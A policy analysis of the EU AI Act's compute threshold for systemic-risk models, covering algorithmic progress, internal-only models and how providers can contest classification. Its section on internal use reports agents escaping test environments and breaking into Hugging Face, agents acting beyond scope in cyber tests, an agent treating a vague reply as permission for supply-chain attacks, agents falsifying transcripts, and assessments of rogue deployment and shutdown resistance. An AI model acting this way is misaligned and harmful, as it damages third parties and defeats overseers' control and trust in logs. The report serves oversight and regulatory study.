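| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
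| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | no estimate | 161.3 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about one fortieth of the training compute. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about a third of the compute in the EU threshold, outscored 14 of the 20 rated models on the list. Some of these differences are within the margin of error. Mistral Large's true score, for example, could be from about 115 to 128, though even 128 would be far below the current leaders' scores.

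The scores are an imperfect measure of what training achieved. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 use extra compute while answering, and developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November 2026, so these older scores may not be comparable with the latest ones.

Most of the models on the list no longer match "the most advanced models" in the EU's definition. They may still be dangerous, but a criminal who can download Kimi K2.5 has little reason to want Mistral Large, so the older model probably adds almost nothing to the danger. On that view, covering Mistral Large is over-inclusion.

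But a model doesn't lose abilities when a better one appears. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored more than 11 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, but about the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. If the best models become able to help with catastrophic attacks, models that trail them by eight months may soon be able to as well. Trailing the best models is strong evidence of low risk only while those models are fairly safe, or when alternatives that look much safer are clearly at least as capable.

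For now, few of the overtaken models cause their developers extra work. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and nearly all of the 33 qualify for this extension. Developers will probably have withdrawn many of them by then. New models that launch behind the frontier don't get the extension.

### How quickly a 10^25 model falls behind

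Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to describe how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same ability. Estimates vary widely. The last column below shows the compute needed, under each estimate, to match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later.

| Source of the estimate | Reduction per year | Compute needed two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 |
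| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 10-fold | 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 to 3.9 × 10^22 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, which excludes gains from better data. Ho and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed in the main training run halved every 8.4 months. The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. That estimate is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and it includes improvements made after the main training run.

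The broad estimates are more relevant to over-inclusion, because an older model has fallen behind whether its competitors improved their algorithms or their data, but they are also the least reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found annual reductions in the compute needed for a given capability ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, and describes its own method as "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The article also notes a criticism that one earlier estimate could be as much as nine times too high.

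If training efficiency improved 60-fold a year, a model with a billion parameters could match a two-year-old model trained with 10^25 FLOP after training on fewer than 500 billion tokens. That seems very unlikely, so the fastest rate probably reflects a few unusually efficient models rather than the whole field.

Differences in compute efficiency between developers can be as large as several years of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that small developers need 60.5 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same capability, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. If that estimate is right, a small developer would need 10^25 FLOP to match a Microsoft model trained with about 1.7 × 10^23. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from choosing training data that suits the benchmarks. Efficiency also varied a lot between models from the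 same company.

Some older causes of inefficiency have largely disappeared. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined a roughly 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. According to Epoch AI, most of the gain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer and from better balancing model size and data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales, although the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolated to 10^23. Large developers already use both, so if a new model above the threshold is weak, the cause is more likely to be poor data or too little fine-tuning.

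### Why GPT-5 probably needed less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much that last stage can matter. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, and estimates of the gap differ. In the capability data, GPT-4.5 has almost six times GPT-5's compute. Epoch's list of models above the threshold still has an older estimate for GPT-4.5 of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make the two nearly equal.

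Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the fine-tuning that follows the main pre-training run. Companies used to use about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems in steps, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch estimates very roughly that these techniques let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

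OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, experimental compute and high-quality data to do so on such a large model. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch's Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

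By the newer estimates, the American threshold of 10^26 would cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scores 12 points higher. The EU's lower threshold covers both. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, so its actual training compute could be above 10^26.

GPT-4.5 is a good example of training compute that added less capability than a competitor achieved elsewhere, but it would be a poor candidate for exemption. Its developer, or a thief with a copy, could add better post-training for about a hundredth of the cost of the main training run if they had the necessary data and expertise. Anyone assessing a large but disappointing model should therefore consider how much inexpensive post-training could improve it. An older model with weak training data may have less room to improve, but testers would have to try improving it to find out.

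### Whether companies waste that much compute

Compute is expensive, so companies have a good reason to avoid training a huge model that might turn out weak. This argument is more convincing at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million, while Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. A failed run at 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would cost less than a thousandth of that budget. It would be a much more serious loss for a university or a small company.

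High costs probably prevent careless spending but not expensive mistakes, because companies don't know in advance which runs will disappoint. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by a preliminary estimate, yet it didn't clearly beat the best competing models on benchmarks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that all major developers were more efficient than small ones, but found no statistically significant link between a developer's efficiency and the size of its models.

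Another reply is that distillation makes the compute count too low as often as waste makes it too high. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, a small early example, kept 97% of its parent's performance with 3% of the training compute. If a company achieved the same ratio with a parent trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the smaller model would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The parent's training compute wouldn't count toward the smaller model's total, but compute used to generate private training data with the parent would.

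DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the 10^25 threshold. Adding the compute needed to generate about 375 billion private tokens with the 400-billion-parameter generator in the earlier example would bring it to the threshold. Since the model scores about as high as GPT-5, counting that compute would probably bring in a capable model that the threshold would otherwise wrongly miss.

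No one has measured whether the count is too low as often as it is too high. Even if the errors were equally common, they wouldn't cancel out, because missing a strong distilled model doesn't make it useful to regulate a weak one. The weak model's provider still has to meet the extra duties.

### What would settle it

Providers already have to send the European Commission their compute estimate and explain how they calculated it. If they also listed separately the compute for parameter updates, inherited training, synthetic data they kept, and synthetic data they discarded, officials could see how many models cross the threshold only because the count includes more than parameter updates. Publishing the totals for each category across all providers would show this without exposing any company's methods.

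Testers could take several overtaken models just above 10^25 FLOP and give each the same modern post-training, using about 1% of its original training compute. They could then compare these models with openly available ones below the threshold on safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. If the older models did no better, regulating them would bring little benefit. If a little post-training brought them close to the current leaders, their low benchmark scores would be a bad reason to exempt them.

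Better estimates of algorithmic progress would show how quickly this group is growing. To get them, researchers would need to train old and new designs at much larger scales than 10^18 FLOP, and vary the data and post-training separately. After four years, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take more than 10^24 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, but 10^21 FLOP if it improves tenfold a year.

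## Whether withheld or heavily safeguarded models are contained

A model as capable as the leading ones may still seem harmless if nobody outside the company can use it, or if the public can use it only through filters that block dangerous requests. According to this argument, outsiders never gain access to the dangerous abilities in either case, so the extra duties cost money without making anyone safer.

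That is a good argument about criminals who want help from a chatbot, but it is much weaker for dangers that begin inside the company. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release led a break-in at another company.

### Internal use under EU and Californian law

The AI Act's duties fall on providers, and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the EU market. The Act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that trains a very large model only to run experiments on it therefore has a good case that the rules don't apply.

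Placement covers more than sales, though. The European Commission includes a model that a company uses only internally, if the work is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. It wants a case-by-case assessment, but its examples suggest these results for a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP:

| What the company does with the model | Likely position under the AI Act |
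|---|---|
| Sells access to it in the EU | covered |
| Ranks job applicants in Germany with it | covered, because it affects people's rights |
| Has it write software for a chatbot sold in the EU | unclear, because the model may be useful without being essential |
| Has it generate training data for a model sold in the EU | unclear, for the same reason |
| Only studies it | outside |

The fourth case could become important. A company could keep its strongest model in-house and sell smaller models trained on its output, and it might never have duties specific to the strongest model.

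Notification can be due before training starts. The Commission also considers that a model's life begins with the main training run, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts for that whole life. A company that plans to sell its model can therefore have duties long before any customer sees it. The definition excludes models still in development, and the guidelines don't reconcile that exclusion with these early duties. The most natural reading is that the early duties apply to models intended for the market, so a model's status depends on plans that the company can change.

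California's SB 53 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on release. The law covers a developer once it starts training a foundation model that will use more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

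### Early warnings about internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, predicted that the most capable systems would first, and perhaps only, exist inside the companies that built them. Such a system can do the work of scarce AI researchers and speed up the development of its successor without competitors or regulators knowing. Apollo was particularly worried that a system with the wrong aims could help build later systems until people lost control of them, or that a small group could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. It is more doubtful that the most capable systems would exist only inside these companies, because companies that spend billions on chips need paying customers.

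In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, criticised the leading companies' safety policies for concentrating on tests shortly before release. It pointed out that pre-release testing suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, whereas an AI model can do harm while its developer is still working on it.

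For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected agents' ability to resist a shutdown to increase considerably within months.

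The pilot was voluntary, and its terms favoured the companies. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to its assessment. The pilot's conclusion is also about what was plausible, whereas a few months later there was an actual case to examine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

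While testing how well several models could exploit security flaws in software, OpenAI tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, compromised parts of the company's own research systems and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where they obtained some private data and credentials.

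OpenAI attributes most of this to an internal-only research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. An internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. The company's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

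OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says some agents refused to participate.

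Here the model was less safe inside the company than outside it, contrary to the usual assumption behind containment, because OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards on its public products. It also wasn't running its main system for checking the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI believes that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate is favourable because the company had improved its monitoring with the hindsight of the investigation.

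Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the research model's parameters. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

Nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so the incident was far from a catastrophe under California's definition. But it shows that an unreleased model can still have effects outside the company that built it. It also exposes a weakness in the EU rules. OpenAI hasn't published the research model's training compute, but a model of that size probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The exclusion for research may still have exempted it from all the extra duties, because OpenAI never planned to put it on the market.

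### How much the test conditions explain

Sceptics can reply that these were unusual circumstances. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, and many of the tasks were impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent that never gives up and has no honest way to succeed is likely to try a dishonest one.

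Anthropic disclosed that, in other incidents that summer, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake had left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the open internet.

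The UK's AI Security Institute then found a similar problem in its own tests. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Seventeen of the 19 recorded actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. The programmer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

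The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the companies had staged their disclosures to advertise how powerful their models were. This seems unlikely in the Hugging Face case, because a second company was the victim and outsiders read a large sample of the agents' records. It seems even less likely of the institute, which has no model to sell.

The test conditions better explain how the agents reached real targets than why they attacked them. Most software doesn't look for a way out of a test environment, even when a careless laboratory has left one. Careless set-ups are also part of the risk, since a company that keeps a model in-house will test it repeatedly, and some of those tests will contain mistakes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions 44 documented cases of agents from major developers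 acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. That count can't be turned into a rate without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### What a safeguard leaves in place

The AI Security Institute had better control of the conditions when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The agents worked in a simulated internet with their cyber classifiers off, so nothing they did could reach a real system. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, which hide harmful code in software that other people will install. These were outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security gives the share of runs in which each model completed one:

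| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra still did this occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

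These figures measure both ability and inclination, because nobody had requested the attacks. They don't show how often the public version would behave this way, since OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such behaviour. The model may also have acted differently in response to signs that it was in a simulation. But a classifier blocks only some requests and answers, and it doesn't remove the model's abilities. Astra's rate was more than four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would matter more if the classifiers failed on the newer model. This is why the European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class.

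The institute later tested ability alone, again with the safeguards disabled. It asked models to take over a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newest model needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No security staff were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. A real attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and the target's defenders.

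How much protection the safeguards give is therefore an important question. In December 2025 the institute could still bypass the protections of every system it had tested, but finding a method that worked across the board took several hours, up from minutes for earlier models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Even a safeguard that usually works can fail against repeated attempts. Suppose one blocked 90% of them. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer with a probability of:

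1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend a user who keeps trying. A single answer is also rarely enough for an attack. Still, a refusal rate of 90% would do more to delay a determined attacker than to stop him.

Safeguards can also make agents less likely to misbehave on their own initiative. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would have attacked. Seven agents could have done much less, because the attackers depended on sharing discoveries, but a company that ran a hundred times as many agents would again have about 700 attackers.

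### The risks that withholding a model reduces

Withholding a model is most effective against misuse by outsiders. If nobody outside the company can send it a request, a terrorist can't ask it for help and a criminal can't use it to write attack code. Anthropic relied on this protection when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was good at finding software flaws.

The benefit lasts only until someone else releases a comparable model. In its 2025 evaluations, the AI Security Institute found that open models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, and data up to February 2026 showed a smaller gap. The institute cautions that open models may take longer to match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even a delay of several months gives software companies time to repair flaws before attackers get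 the same tools.

The other dangers depend much more on what kind of model the company is withholding:

| Risk | Effect of withholding the model | If it only makes videos or forecasts weather |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | mostly removed for a time | convincing fakes at worst |
| Theft | reduced a little | a thief could make fakes without filters |
| Misuse by insiders | not reduced | the same fakes |
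| Autonomous action | not reduced, and worse if internal controls are weaker | very unlikely |
| Use in AI research | not reduced, and possibly increased | minor |

Any valuable model on a company's computers can be stolen, whether or not customers can use it. Withholding the model hides some of its value from potential thieves and gives them fewer ways in, but a successful thief still gets a copy without the filters. In August, OpenAI responded to Astra's cyber abilities with stronger protection and encryption of the model's parameters, isolated test environments and tighter limits on access. The July incident showed why such measures are necessary. Agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI hasn't reported that any model was stolen, but a skilled human intruder might have used the same weaknesses.

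Withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent misuse by employees, who need access to do their jobs. Some also need versions without safeguards, because testers can't measure dangerous abilities that a filter blocks. An employee could misuse such a version, or a manager could use it to gain power over competitors or a government.

A company that withholds its best model may also use it more heavily in its own research. A model that writes training code or chooses data for its successor could pass on its faults, and reviewers might not notice them among thousands of changes. There is no public evidence that this has caused serious harm.

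This is weak evidence about withheld video or weather models, because all the incidents involved agents that could write code, use tools and pursue a task for hours or days. A weather model produces grids of numbers and couldn't break out of a test environment, even if its developers were careless. If such a model is harmless, it is because its capabilities are limited, so it would be nearly as harmless after release. A video generator is a slightly harder case, since a stolen copy could produce fakes without a watermark, but that harm falls far short of California's definition of catastrophe.

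Internal-only status is therefore a poor basis for an exemption. Such an exemption would remove the duties covering the agents that most need watching, and it would add little to the case for exempting narrow models, since there is already a better argument for that.

### Evidence that would support a claim of containment

A clean record is the evidence a company would find easiest to offer. Its value depends on the number of runs behind it. If an agent completes n independent runs without escaping, a standard statistical rule puts the escape rate, with 95% confidence, below about:

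3 ÷ n

So 30,000 clean runs would support a claim that fewer than one run in 10,000 leads to an escape. A company that launched a million similar runs could still have up to 100 escapes. The rule also assumes that the agents act separately and that the test runs resemble later ones, and both assumptions failed badly in July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

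Deliberate attempts to break the containment are better evidence. Outside testers could ask the strongest available agents to escape from a copy of the company's research environment, with the same permissions and software that ordinary experiments use. Other testers could try to steal a dummy file that stands in for the model. The company would publish how many attempts succeeded, how long monitoring took to detect them and how long staff took to respond. OpenAI already requires its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

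Monitoring also has to cover the right work. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This rule would have covered the July tests if it had existed then.

The records have to be trustworthy too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but they show that a company shouldn't rely on logs its agents can alter. It would need a separate record of what each agent did and who had access to the model, stored on a system the agents can't reach.

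Someone other than the company should check all this. METR's work at four companies is a useful model, provided that future participants can't quietly withdraw or decide which findings to remove. After a serious incident, METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose which dates were covered and could redact non-public information, although METR believes the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

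All of this would be a heavy and mostly pointless burden for a company withholding a weather model. The company could instead test whether the model can write code, use tools or give instructions, even after some retraining. If the tests showed that it can't, as expected, nobody would need to prove that the model was contained.

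## How a provider can contest systemic-risk status in the EU

A provider can contest its model's systemic-risk status in the EU by arguing either that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that it is just as capable but still poses no systemic risk. It can't do so by pointing to filters or restricted access. The European Commission has explained the first argument in some detail but has said very little about the second. The provider has to make either argument when it first notifies the Commission, which may be before it has trained the model. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any provider having tried.

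This example of a hypothetical company shows how the procedure works. The company makes software for film studios and plans to train a text-to-video model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 2 × 10^25 will be used to train on full-HD clips. It has reserved about 5,900 H100 chips. At 50% utilisation they will perform 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so training will take 92 days. The finished model will turn written prompts into short videos and won't produce text or code.

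### The estimate and the two-week deadline

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model above the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The film company is trying to rebut that presumption or to show that it doesn't matter in this case.

The provider has to estimate the model's training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. If it is below, the Commission expects the provider to keep monitoring compute during and after training, because a longer run or later fine-tuning could still take the model over the threshold.

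The film company's model is clearly above the compute threshold. Even if the company's estimate were 30% too high, the largest error the Commission accepts, the true total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The notification only has to give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. Arguments against classification are optional, but the European Commission's *Article 52* allows a provider to present them "with its notification" and mentions no later date. If the provider commits to the full run on 1 March, its evidence is due by 15 March, even if training doesn't begin until May. A provider that expects to contest its status should therefore start collecting evidence before it commits to the run.

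### Arguing that the model isn't advanced enough

The Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the Commission accepts that a model without those capabilities doesn't pose systemic risks. A provider using this argument has to show that its model has fallen short, or will fall short, of the most advanced models.

The Commission wants benchmark results, and it accepts forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet. The film company could train small versions of its model with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, test each one, and extend the trend to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The full model would take 23 times as much compute as the largest version tested, which is a long way to extrapolate. The forecast would miss any ability that appears suddenly at larger scales.

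Providers can also use evidence other than benchmarks. The Commission strongly advises them to describe anything else that could affect what the model can do, including its architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, input and output types, the tools it is likely to use, and how much material it can handle at once. For a video generator, this information may be more useful than the forecast. The company can show that its model learned from captioned clips, produces only video and cannot use software tools, which is enough for a regulator to see that it won't run a cyberattack.

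Whether that is enough depends on which models officials use for comparison, and the guidelines don't specify this for video generators. If officials use only other video generators, the company has to show that its model is clearly worse than the best ones. Officials could see that this contradicts the company's advertising, which tells film studios that the model is excellent.

The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. This favours a provider whose model is already behind, but is less helpful to one that expects its model to lead at release and fall behind a year later as the standard rises.

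### How far the model exceeds the threshold

The Commission will consider how strongly a model's compute suggests that it is among the most advanced, and how far that compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP presumably has an easier case to make than one whose model used 2 × 10^26, but the Commission hasn't published a scale for either factor.

The film company's model used 2.3 times the threshold amount of training compute, but less than 5% of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch's records. As the largest runs grow, a multiple of 10^25 will become a poorer guide to whether a model is near the frontier, unless the Commission raises the threshold.

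The company should also break down its total training compute. Without the full-HD clips, training would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. The guidelines allow this argument because officials must consider anything besides compute that affects the model's capabilities. If the company can show that full-HD training makes the picture sharper and adds no new abilities, the excess over 10^25 FLOP should count for little.

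### How much proof is enough

The provider has the burden of producing evidence. Under Article 52, it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. If the provider denies that the model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission will check whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the model has them.

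The guidelines don't define "manifestly". Calling a presumption into question is normally easier than disproving it, since a serious doubt may be enough. But a manifest doubt has to be obvious from the evidence, so the presumption would probably stand if experts were closely divided. The film company would be unwise to rely on a single benchmark on which its model came just behind the leader. Its case would be stronger if it showed low forecast scores across many tests and gave a technical reason why the model can't do better.

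The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, has a very similar clause. In September 2023 the Commission accepted arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser shouldn't have "gatekeeper" status although they exceeded the law's numerical thresholds. It rejected ByteDance's case for exempting TikTok, and the EU's General Court dismissed the company's challenge in July 2024. These decisions are only a rough guide to AI, because they depended on a platform's position in its market, which is easier to document than the absence of a dangerous ability. The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission open a market investigation when a provider has raised a serious doubt, whereas Article 52 has no equivalent step between acceptance and rejection.

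Providers could contest systemic-risk status more easily if they knew which tests officials trusted. The AI Act empowers the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators to the compute threshold, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for measures that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. The Commission doesn't seem close to adding them. An internal Commission note, described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and systemic-risk criteria among the tasks that could wait.

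The best substitute may be six technical reports that the European Commission (2025) published through its Joint Research Centre. The reports draw on work with outside experts on how to categorise general-purpose models and recognise when one might pose systemic risks. A provider could use their methods, but the Commission would be free to prefer others.

### Arguing that an advanced model is harmless

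A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. Read literally, Article 52(2) describes this argument, since it concerns a model that meets the capability condition but doesn't present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that a provider may rely on reasons other than weak capabilities.

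The guidelines give no example of a reason that would succeed, but they rule out arguments based on mitigations that the provider has introduced or plans to introduce. The Commission considers that a model with mitigations still poses risks that need ongoing assessment. The provider can therefore use mitigations to help meet its duties, but they don't exempt it from those duties.

This is a sensible rule. Suppose the film company won an exemption because its service refused to make videos of politicians. The systemic-risk rules would no longer require the company to keep that filter, and it could weaken the filter to please customers. The Commission could reopen the case, but only after learning of the change.

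It is much harder to tell a mitigation from one of the model's "specific characteristics". The table applies the rule to arguments the film company might make. The results are predictions based on the wording of the guidelines, because the Commission has published no decisions.

| The company's argument | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The service refuses prompts that name politicians | rejected | a filter is a mitigation |
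| The service adds a watermark to every clip | rejected | a watermark is a mitigation |
| The model can't produce text, code or commands | relevant | this is a limit of the model itself |
| The training data contained no footage of people | unclear | this limits the model, but the company may have done it to reduce risk |
| Only 40 film studios have access | unclear | few people can use the model, but the company could change that |
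| Free generators make equally convincing fakes | unclear | the model may add little risk |

It is unclear under the guidelines whether excluding footage of people from the training data would help the company's case. The guidelines list data curation among the facts that help to show a model's capabilities, so the exclusion could support the claim that the model isn't advanced. But if the company concedes that the model is advanced, officials might call the exclusion a mitigation and disregard it.

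A workable test would be whether the limit remains when someone else has a copy of the model. A thief could leave out the company's prompt filter and watermarking software, so those are mitigations, but couldn't get computer code from a model that can't produce text. The lack of human footage is in between, because fine-tuning might teach the model to generate people, and the company would have to test how much data and compute this took. Even a model that couldn't generate people could fake an explosion at a refinery.

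The argument about access has some legal support. Reach is part of the EU's definition of systemic risk, and Recital 111 allows thresholds to reflect how a provider releases a model and how many people use it. But the number of customers isn't really a characteristic of the model. If the Commission accepted this argument at all, it would need to make the exemption depend on the company's sales.

The argument about free generators depends on the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the definition of systemic risk. If generators trained with 10^24 FLOP can deceive voters just as well, deception isn't a risk specific to the most capable models. The European Commission has also said that which models belong to the class may change as society adapts to more advanced models. A provider could therefore argue that platforms and viewers have become good at spotting fakes, but it would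 need evidence.

The strongest argument against all of these is in Recital 111, under which a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". If officials apply that strictly, almost no model could use this route. But legislators wrote an exception into Article 52 and presumably meant some models to qualify for it. The most plausible candidate is a model that leads the field in an ability with little potential for harm.

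This route matters most if the Commission compares video generators only with each other, because the provider of the best one then has no other argument. The film company should therefore present both arguments, and the second would have to focus on harmful manipulation.

### The decision and the duties in the meantime

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and can see the Commission's case file, except for other parties' confidential information. The final decision must give reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

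Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision, although it gives the provider only two weeks to notify. Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties either. In the film company's case, the dates could look like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company commits to the 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP run |
| 15 March | Last day to notify and attach arguments |
| 1 May | The main training run starts |
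| About 10 June | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| End of July | Training finishes |
| 1 October | The Commission informs the company of its decision |

The European Commission's FAQ states that if a provider's arguments fail, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment its model meets the compute threshold. On that basis, the company's duties would start around 10 June. A cautious company would start on 1 May, because the guidelines also describe risk assessment as continuing throughout the model's life, which begins with the main run.

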